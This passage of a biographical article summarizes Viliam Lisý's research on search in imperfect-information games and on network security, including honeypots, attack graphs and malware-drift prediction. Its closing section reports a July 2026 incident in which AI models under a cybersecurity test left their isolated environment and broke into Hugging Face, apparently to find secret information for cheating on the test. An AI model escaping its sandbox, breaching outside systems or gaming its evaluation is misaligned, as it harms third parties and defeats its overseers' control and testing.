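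If a program searches from only those two states, the simulated opponent effectively knows where the player's ship is and always sinks it within two turns. The player needs at least three turns to win, so every move appears certain to lose, and the search recommends playing at random. Searching from all four states corrects this, because the simulated opponent must also guess.

The public state also determines what information a value function needs when the search stops before the end of the game. In a 2023 paper on such functions, Kovařík, Lisý and four colleagues trained value networks for three games and used them in a depth-limited version of CFR. Exploitability rose roughly in proportion to the networks' error, according to the abstract in Starfos. With networks that were not difficult to train, the algorithm did as well as CFR with access to the whole game.

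### Opponents who make mistakes

To win more from a weak opponent than equilibrium play does, a program needs a model of how opponents go wrong. A common one is quantal response, in which a player chooses better actions more often but does not always choose the best. In its usual form, the probability of action a is

P(a) = e<sup>λu(a)</sup> / Σ<sub>b</sub> e<sup>λu(b)</sup>,

where u(a) is the action's expected payoff and λ measures how rational the player is. At λ = 0, the player chooses at random, and as λ grows, the player approaches perfect play. With λ = 1, a player choosing between actions worth 1 and 0 picks the better one 73 percent of the time. If the difference is 2, this rises to 88 percent, so costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

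Suppose a player hides a coin in one hand and the opponent guesses which. The opponent wins 4 for finding it in the left hand, 1 for finding it in the right and nothing for a wrong guess. At equilibrium, the player uses the left hand one time in five, which makes both guesses worth 0.8. The table compares how this strategy and two others do against a quantal opponent with λ = 1 and against a perfect one.

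| Coin in the left hand | Average loss to the quantal opponent | Average loss to a perfect opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time (equilibrium) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% of the time | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Never | 0.73 | 1.00 |

Moving away from equilibrium saves 0.09 against the quantal opponent but risks losing an extra 0.10 to a perfect one. Going further loses more to both opponents. If the coin is never in the left hand, the right hand is so clearly the better guess that even the quantal opponent picks it 73 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent when the coin is in the left hand one time in ten.

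Milec, Jakub Černý, Lisý and Bo An studied this trade-off in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2021). They distinguished two kinds of solution. In the first, the player responds as well as possible to the opponent's current behaviour, which in the coin game means never using the left hand. In the second, the player commits to a strategy while anticipating how the opponent will respond to it, which means using the left hand about 7 percent of the time. They proved that both kinds are computationally hard to find, so they tested approximations based on CFR. One approximation exploited quantal opponents better than earlier variants while losing less to a perfect opponent.

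In a 2024 paper, Milec, Kubíček and Lisý brought this kind of exploitation into search during play. Their methods use a model of the opponent to compute a response in real time, even to a strategy the program has not encountered before. One version lets the user control how much the program risks. Existing methods for such cautious responses failed when combined with limited look-ahead, so the researchers devised a new one. According to the abstract in Starfos, it outperformed the best previous methods against Slumbot, one of the poker programs that Lisý and Bowling had tested with LBR.

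### Adding search to a trained network

Training DeepStack's networks required first solving millions of poker situations. Policy-gradient methods don't need those solutions. Instead, a program plays against itself and adjusts its neural network to choose successful actions more often. One of these methods, Regularized Nash Dynamics (RNaD), underlies a program that reached expert human level at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. RNaD penalizes the network for straying from a reference strategy and gradually changes that strategy, which steers play towards equilibrium.

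The trained network still makes obvious mistakes. In the Battleships endgame above, only five squares are worth shooting at, but after three days of training, RNaD chose one of them less than 45 percent of the time. Kubíček, Burch and Lisý therefore designed SePoT, which adds search during play without using it during training.

A program that looks only a few moves ahead needs to estimate what happens afterwards, which depends on how the opponent continues. SePoT builds on a 2018 idea by Brown, Sandholm and Brandon Amos, who let the opponent choose, at the end of the look-ahead, among several ways of playing the rest of the game. SePoT creates these alternatives by shifting the network's strategy in several directions, which it learns by tracking how the strategy changes during training. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of each alternative from the games RNaD plays anyway.

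During a match, a search has four steps:

1. SePoT lists every history consistent with the public information.
2. It queries the policy network about earlier decisions to calculate how likely its own play was to lead to each of its information sets.
3. It uses the critic to estimate what the opponent can expect from each of theirs, and sets up DeepStack's modified game with these values.
4. It solves this game to a limited depth with CFR+, a faster version of CFR. At the limit, the opponent picks the continuation that is worst for SePoT.

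SePoT can calculate these probabilities and values afresh at any point, so unlike DeepStack, it does not have to search at every decision. This helps in Battleships on larger boards, where more than 10<sup>20</sup> states may be possible once the ships are in place. SePoT can follow the policy network at first and start searching when enough shots have narrowed the possibilities.

For each of six games, Kubíček and colleagues trained three RNaD networks with SePoT and three without it, each for three days, and then ran more than 100,000 matches. When SePoT searched only situations with fewer than 100,000 histories, its average reward in Battleships was 0.07 on a 3 × 3 board, 0.84 on a 5 × 5 board and 0.42 on a 7 × 7 board. In three versions of Goofspiel, it was between 0.01 and 0.04. All the gains were statistically significant, but those in Goofspiel were small because most situations there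 exceeded the limit, so SePoT rarely searched.

They also measured exploitability in two small games, five-card Goofspiel and a simplified poker called Leduc hold'em. Search reduced exploitability or left it unchanged, and in Goofspiel, looking two or three actions ahead worked better than looking one ahead.

SePoT still depends on the rules, because a programmer must supply a function for each game that reconstructs all the states consistent with the public information. The search is also limited by the quality of the critic and the alternative strategies, which may not include the opponent's best reply.

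### Searching in a learned model

*Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025), presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, introduces LAMIR, an algorithm that addresses both the need for rules and the size of the public states. LAMIR builds on MuZero, a program that learned its own model of chess, Go and other games with perfect information and searched in that model. A program that learns its own model could, for example, play a commercial video game without access to the source code.

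LAMIR trains several networks on complete records of simulated games. One turns what a player knows into a list of numbers. Another takes both players' lists and actions and predicts the next lists, the reward and whether the game is over. A third predicts which actions are legal. During a match, LAMIR needs neither the simulator nor the rules.

A perfect copy of a large game would still be too large to search, so LAMIR also learns to simplify it. For each public state, it creates at most L representative information sets per player and assigns each real information set to the most similar representative. In Texas hold'em, this would mean replacing the 1,326 possible private hands with at most L types of hand. Earlier poker programs also grouped hands, but LAMIR learns its groups from play, using measures of similarity that do not depend on the game. Kubíček and Lisý tried three measures,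 based on the legal actions alone, the legal actions with RNaD's current strategy, and both of these with the player's past actions.

LAMIR then uses continual re-solving in the simplified game. As in SePoT, there are learned continuations at the depth limit, but in LAMIR both players choose one. With A actions per player and L representatives, looking one move ahead involves at most L²(1 + A²) positions, or 17,000 for 13 actions and ten representatives. Doubling the number of representatives quadruples this maximum.

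Kubíček and Lisý first tested LAMIR on two games small enough to measure exploitability exactly, five-card Goofspiel and a small version of Oshi-Zumo. With enough representatives, all three kinds of grouping gave less exploitable strategies than the RNaD network trained alongside LAMIR. The largest public state in Goofspiel contains 30 information sets. When LAMIR could use 30 representatives and grouped information sets by past actions, it gave each set its own representative and so reconstructed the game's structure. Its strategy was still somewhat exploitable, mainly because the model predicted some rewards wrongly.

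In larger versions of Goofspiel, where a public state can contain over 10<sup>18</sup> states, LAMIR played more than 100,000 matches against separately trained RNaD networks. The table gives its win rates, with margins of error below half a percentage point.

| Basis for grouping | 10 cards | 13 cards | 15 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal actions | 54.5% | 60.7% | 80.5% |
| RNaD strategy | 61.6% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

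With 13 cards, SePoT had won only about 52 percent, so searching everywhere in a simplified game helped more than searching the exact game in a few places. The 80.5 percent is harder to interpret because RNaD trained on 3 million games regardless of the number of cards, and so may have been a weaker opponent in the largest game. Neither kind of grouping was consistently better, and Kubíček and Lisý would prefer the program to learn what to group by.

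The method does not yet model chance events such as dealing cards, which rules out ordinary poker, and a large number of possible actions would still slow it down. Grouping can also make the player in the simplified game forget something, because two situations that the player could once distinguish may later share a representative. This is imperfect recall, which Lisý had described in his habilitation lecture as a way to stop games from growing exponentially. CFR's usual guarantee requires players who never forget, though a weaker condition can be enough. Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo meet that condition, but Battleships, Stratego and dark chess (in which players see only part of the board) do not.

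### Work with Tuomas Sandholm

In 2026, Kubíček and Lisý published two papers with Sandholm, whose program Libratus had been DeepStack's rival. Both are about safe re-solving, which guarantees that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the old one, called the blueprint, so the guarantee is weak if the blueprint is highly exploitable.

*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) illustrates the problem with a variant of matching pennies. The opponent secretly chooses heads or tails. The player wins 1 for matching the choice and 0 for missing, but can also forfeit and lose 1, which is never sensible. The blueprint forfeits half the time and otherwise plays heads, so it earns 0 against heads and −0.5 against tails.

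In DeepStack's modified game, the opponent can accept those values and stop. If the player keeps forfeiting half the time, the opponent gains nothing by playing on, so the blueprint is an equilibrium of the modified game. A solver may therefore return the blueprint unchanged, even though the player could guarantee 0.5 in the real game by choosing heads and tails equally often.

The remedy is to make the simulated opponent play on from every information set with a small probability, proportional to how likely that set is under the blueprint. Forfeiting then lowers the player's expected payoff, so the solver stops choosing it. In tests on Goofspiel, Leduc hold'em and Liar's Dice, this never increased exploitability and in some cases more than halved it. It performed about as well as unsafe solving, which assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint, while keeping the safety guarantee.

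The paper also helps to explain why DeepStack's team found in early experiments that their modified game worked better than max-margin, a later design that many researchers considered superior. Max-margin maximizes the smallest improvement over the blueprint, and Kubíček and colleagues prove that this can exclude good strategies when the blueprint is poor. In the example, max-margin chooses heads three quarters of the time, because this improves on the blueprint by 0.75 against both heads and tails. But the player then earns only 0.25 against tails, half of what choosing heads and tails equally often would guarantee.

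The second paper, *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026), from August, replaces CFR during play with further training of the policy network. It uses a small temporary network to decide when the simulated opponent stops or plays on. Another network generates possible hidden states, so the program never has to list them all.

They also prove that a fixed reference strategy limits the damage from further training, even without the modified game. If the reference has exploitability ε, the largest payoff is R and the penalty for leaving the reference has strength η, the new strategy's exploitability is at most

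ε + R√(4ε/η).

With ε = 0.01 and both R and η equal to 1, the limit is 0.21, far above the original 0.01. The limit also applies only when the program solves the whole game. A strategy that stays within the limit in one part of a game may be more exploitable when combined with the strategy for the rest.

In small games, the extra training clearly improved weak blueprints, but the version with the modified game made the strongest ones in Goofspiel and Leduc hold'em slightly worse. Kubíček and colleagues suspect sampling noise and too little time to converge. In large Battleships, the program with further training won over 80 percent of matches against the blueprint, which received the same additional computing time. In the large games, every version also did better than the search method from Ataraxos, a superhuman Stratego program. That method takes only one training step per decision. The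 unsafe version often won more than the safe one, though such matches do not measure exploitability. After each match, the program has to discard what it learned, because changing the network for one situation damages its play in others.

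## Network security research and public comments on AI

Since 2012, Lisý has also published on network security, where defenders and attackers hide information from each other much as card players do. Christopher Kiekintveld of the University of Texas at El Paso co-wrote many of these papers.

### Honeypots

A honeypot is a decoy computer that holds nothing valuable. An administrator adds it to a network to attract attackers, waste their time, and record what they do. Convincing honeypots are expensive because they need realistic activity, so an administrator can run only a few and must decide what kind of machine each should imitate.

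*Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Selection in Computer Networks* (Píbil, Lisý and colleagues, 2012) models this decision as a zero-sum game. Each real server has a value, which the attacker gains and the defender loses if the attacker chooses that server. The defender gives each honeypot an apparent value. The attacker sees the values of all the machines and knows how many are honeypots, but not which ones. The attacker gains nothing by attacking a honeypot.

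Making a honeypot look as valuable as possible is not always best. If the real servers are worth 4 and 3 and the honeypot appears to be worth 5, a sophisticated attacker may suspect a trap and attack the server worth 4 instead.

The smallest game in the paper has one server and one honeypot. The server is equally likely to be worth 1 or 2, and only the defender knows which. The table shows how much an attacker who knows the defender's rule can gain on average.

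| Apparent value of the honeypot | Attacker's average gain |
|---|---|
| No honeypot | 1.5 |
| Always 1 | 1.25 |
| Always 2 | 1 |
| 1 or 2 at random | 0.875 |
| Same as the real server | 0.75 |

If the honeypot always looks like a 2, an attacker who sees a 1 and a 2 knows that the 1 is real. An optimal rule for the defender is to have the honeypot copy the server, so that the attacker sees two identical machines and has to guess.

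In larger networks, the defender may have to randomize. Píbil and colleagues computed equilibrium strategies for five real servers, worth between 1 and 4, and up to five honeypots. A defender who always imitated the most valuable type of server gained almost nothing from having more than one honeypot, while the equilibrium strategy kept improving as the number grew. With five honeypots, an attacker who chose targets at random did almost as well against the equilibrium strategy as one who chose carefully, so the servers' apparent values were of little help to the attacker.

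In the equilibrium strategy, honeypots rarely imitated the least valuable servers. The mix of honeypot values changed little as more honeypots were added, so administrators could use roughly the same mix for any number of them. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of machines, which limits the method to small networks.

### Attack graphs

Attacks on real networks usually take several steps. An attack graph shows which actions an attacker could take, what each one requires and what it makes possible. Software can build such graphs from network scans and databases of known vulnerabilities.

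In *Optimal Network Security Hardening Using Attack Graph Games*, Durkota, Lisý, Bošanský and Kiekintveld (2015) used attack graphs to decide which machines honeypots should imitate. Karel Durkota was a doctoral student in Prague, and he thanks Lisý in his thesis as his "supervisor specialist" (Durkota, 2018).

Each action in the graph has a cost and a probability of success. In the paper's illustration, the attacker wants to reach a database worth 1,000. From inside the network there are two ways to do so. One costs 5 and works 45 percent of the time. The other costs 20 in total and works 21 percent of the time, so as a fallback it is worth 0.21 · 1,000 − 20 = 190. Trying the better way first is therefore worth

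0.45 · 1,000 + 0.55 · 190 − 5 ≈ 550.

Suppose the defender adds one honeypot that imitates the database. The attacker now has a 50 percent chance of picking the honeypot, which would end the attack. The same plan is worth only ½ · (0.45 · 1,000 + 0.55 · 190) − 5 ≈ 272.

The defender moves first. The attacker knows how many honeypots of each type there are, but not which machines they are, and responds with the best possible plan. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. The algorithm tries every allocation of honeypots and works out the attacker's best plan against each. Finding that plan is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every large graph, so the algorithm reuses earlier results and skips plans that cannot be optimal. For the hardest network in the tests, it found the best plan in 406 seconds, compared with 1,951 seconds for SPUDD, a general-purpose planning program.

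Durkota and colleagues then studied a model of a small business network. The database was worth 5,000, the server 2,500, the remote-access gateway 2,000 and each workstation 1,000. A honeypot cost 2 percent of the value of the machine it imitated.

A defender with only one honeypot should imitate the server, even though the database is worth twice as much. The server is a bottleneck on the way to the database, so a decoy there helps to protect both. With two honeypots, the defender should imitate the server and the gateway. Imitating the database as well is worthwhile only with three. Total loss was lowest with six honeypots, or with nine if honeypots cost half as much. Choosing honeypots at random roughly doubled the loss.

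An administrator can only estimate an attacker's costs, rewards and chances of success. Durkota and colleagues introduced errors of up to 30 percent in all three and found that a defender with six honeypots could have done only 17 percent better with exact information. Errors in the success probabilities mattered most, while errors in the attacker's costs made almost no difference.

These results come from simulations with randomly chosen attack costs and a perfectly rational attacker. Durkota and colleagues left tests on real networks for later.

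In 2016, Lisý, Davis and Bowling applied CFR, the algorithm DeepStack uses to solve poker situations, to security games with several moves.

### Randomized detection and the naval research grant

From October 2013 to September 2015, Lisý led a project called "Optimizing Heterogeneous Intrusion Detection System Against Rational Adversary", funded by Office of Naval Research Global, part of the US Navy's research office. An intrusion detection system monitors a network for signs of attack, and a rational adversary adapts to it. The 2015 attack-graph paper acknowledges a grant from the same office, probably the one for this project.

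A 2014 paper on the same problem, *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* by Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, had Czech funding instead. It considers a detector that raises an alarm when activity exceeds a threshold. In its example, an attacker tries to guess a password, and the defender decides how many login attempts per second justify an inspection. A low threshold causes false alarms when users forget their passwords, but if the threshold is high and never changes, an attacker who knows it can stay just within it.

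The remedy is to vary the threshold at random. Suppose an undetected attack earns the attacker its strength, and getting caught costs 2. With the threshold fixed at 8, the attacker chooses strength 8 and earns 8. If the defender lowers the threshold to 4 with probability q, an attack of strength 8 earns

8(1 − q) − 2q = 8 − 10q

on average, while an attack of strength 4 always earns 4. Once q reaches 0.4, the stronger attack is no longer more profitable. The defender can therefore halve the strength of the attack while accepting the extra false alarms only 40 percent of the time.

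Lisý and colleagues tested the idea using measured error rates from a real intrusion detection system. When the attacker knew the defender's probabilities, randomizing reduced the defender's expected cost by 5 to 20 percent compared with the best fixed threshold across 34 sets of error rates, with an average reduction of 15 percent. When neither side knew the other's strategy, the average reduction fell to 9 percent. The defender benefits from disclosure because an attacker who doesn't know the strategy also has to randomize, and some of the resulting attacks are stronger.

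Even two thresholds gave substantial savings, so the system can be mostly simple. However, the figures were calculated rather than measured in trials with human attackers, and the model assumes that all rational attackers have the same costs and rewards.

### Paying for information

Lisý later turned to machine learning problems that need not involve an opponent, working with Jaromír Janisch and Tomáš Pevný, both at CTU. One such problem is classifying something when each piece of information takes resources to obtain. A doctor, for example, wants an accurate diagnosis without ordering every possible test, and the most useful next test depends on the results so far.

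In *Classification with Costly Features using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Janisch, Pevný and Lisý trained a program to make these decisions one at a time. At each step, it either buys another piece of information, called a feature, or gives its answer. A wrong answer adds a penalty of 1, and a feature with price c adds a penalty of λc, where λ sets how much saving money matters relative to accuracy. If λ is 0.05, a final feature with a price of 1 is worth buying only if it lowers the chance of a wrong answer by more than five percentage points.

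Other researchers had framed the problem this way in 2011, but their program used a linear formula to estimate the value of each choice. Janisch and colleagues replaced the formula with a neural network, which greatly improved the results on six of eight public datasets. The other two were small datasets on which the linear version already worked well. The full program was competitive with two leading algorithms designed for the problem. On a physics dataset, it classified 40 percent of the cases using fewer than 15 of the 50 features.

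They also let the program pass difficult cases to a separate classifier that sees all the features. This usually helped, but on one dataset this classifier had nearly memorized the training examples, and the program learned to rely on it too much. Six of the eight datasets gave every feature the same price and the other two used random prices, so the experiments do not show how much the method would save in a hospital or a security team. A follow-up, *Classification with Costly Features in Hierarchical Deep Sets* (2019), extends the approach to structured data, where the number of available features varies from case to case.

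### Training agents to test networks

Penetration testers look for weaknesses in a network by attacking it with its owner's permission. Researchers can train programs to do this on simulated networks, which are fast enough for training but often too simple to be realistic, or on networks of virtual machines, which are realistic but slow.

*NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) combines a simulator with a network of virtual machines. An agent trained in the simulator can act in the virtual network through the same interface, so researchers can test whether its skills depend on the simulator's simplifications. In the paper's experiments, an agent trained only in simulation worked in the virtual network.

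Janisch and colleagues also objected to the common practice of testing an agent on the same network it trained on. An agent with a standard neural network did well on its training networks but poorly on networks of a different size and layout. A second design, which can handle networks of any size, did well on both, although they call this initial evidence. The experiments used eight simple scenarios with at most 20 actions per attempt.

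NASimEmu still leaves out much of what makes real networks difficult. It allows an attack on a vulnerable service wherever that service runs, although a real administrator may have fixed the flaw. It also has no defender who can respond to the attacker, whereas such a defender was central to the honeypot and attack-graph games. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), a paper on a newer simulator, includes NASimEmu in its survey of attack simulators and notes its emphasis on unfamiliar networks.

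### Predicting future malware

Lisý has also worked with the antivirus company Avast (now part of Gen). *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues, 2024) lists him at both Avast and CTU. The researchers did most of the work for the paper in 2022.

Malware detectors become less accurate over time because malware changes, partly to avoid them. This is an example of concept drift, in which new data gradually stop resembling the data a program learned from. Companies usually respond by retraining their detectors regularly. Bošanský and colleagues asked whether they could predict some of the changes and train on them in advance. They gave three reasons to think they could: malware that is spreading now will probably keep spreading, malware authors copy each other's techniques, and they make small, easy changes to escape detection.

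Bošanský and colleagues compared two ways of generating examples of future malware. Adversarial training makes small changes to known examples so that the current detector misses them, then adds the results to the training data. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) use one network to produce artificial examples and another that learns to distinguish them from real ones. They trained GANs to learn how families of malware had changed and to apply similar changes to recent examples. Both methods produced numerical descriptions of files, not working malware.

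The comparison was stricter than in much earlier work because the baseline detector was retrained regularly. Adversarial training made detectors more robust against artificial attacks but did not predict real malware well. Malware authors will not necessarily make the changes that fool today's detector. The GANs did better, though the improvement on a public dataset was minor. On Avast's own data, they increased the share of malware detected by up to 10 percent in some cases.

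Other researchers have instead tried to reduce the resources used for retraining. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) tests retraining a detector only when one of two machine learning methods detects a change in the data.

### Public comments on AI

Lisý often explains technology news on Czech Television. A departmental list of media appearances, which includes CTU's Artificial Intelligence Center, goes back to his interviews after DeepStack. In May 2017, he discussed the WannaCry ransomware attack. Two undated interviews listed soon after covered DeepStack, its possible uses and the risks of AI, including whether people should fear losing control of robots. He later spoke to Mall TV about the poker program and to the newspaper *Blesk* about AI research and its resemblance to the human brain.

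His later television appearances followed the news about AI:

- a live demonstration of ChatGPT on a morning programme
- the use of AI to complete the Beatles song "Now and Then"
- Sora, OpenAI's video generator
- the Czech national AI strategy
- the AI Action Summit in Paris and the challenges of European regulation, in 2025
- the Genesis Mission, a US programme intended to speed up scientific innovation

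The list gives the topics of these interviews but not his answers, so it does not show whether he supports European AI regulation or how serious he thinks the risks of AI are.

His comments on a July 2026 incident are better documented. OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to AIC, Lisý said on the programme *90' ČT24* that the case was unique because "the AI model wasn't tasked with escaping the confined space". The model had broken into the company while pursuing its original task. He added that researchers commonly test unpredictable software in isolation, and that during an attack such software behaves like a human attacker but works much faster. He did not discuss alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), catastrophic risk or AI policy in these comments.

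Experts disagreed about how much of the behaviour to attribute to the models. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools objected that people had chosen to switch off safeguards and that the system had followed its instructions. OpenAI said that those instructions called for complex attacks, and that the models had reached the internet without human direction, looking for secret information that would help them cheat on the test. Lisý's point is compatible with both accounts, since a model can be told to attack a test system without being told to leave it.
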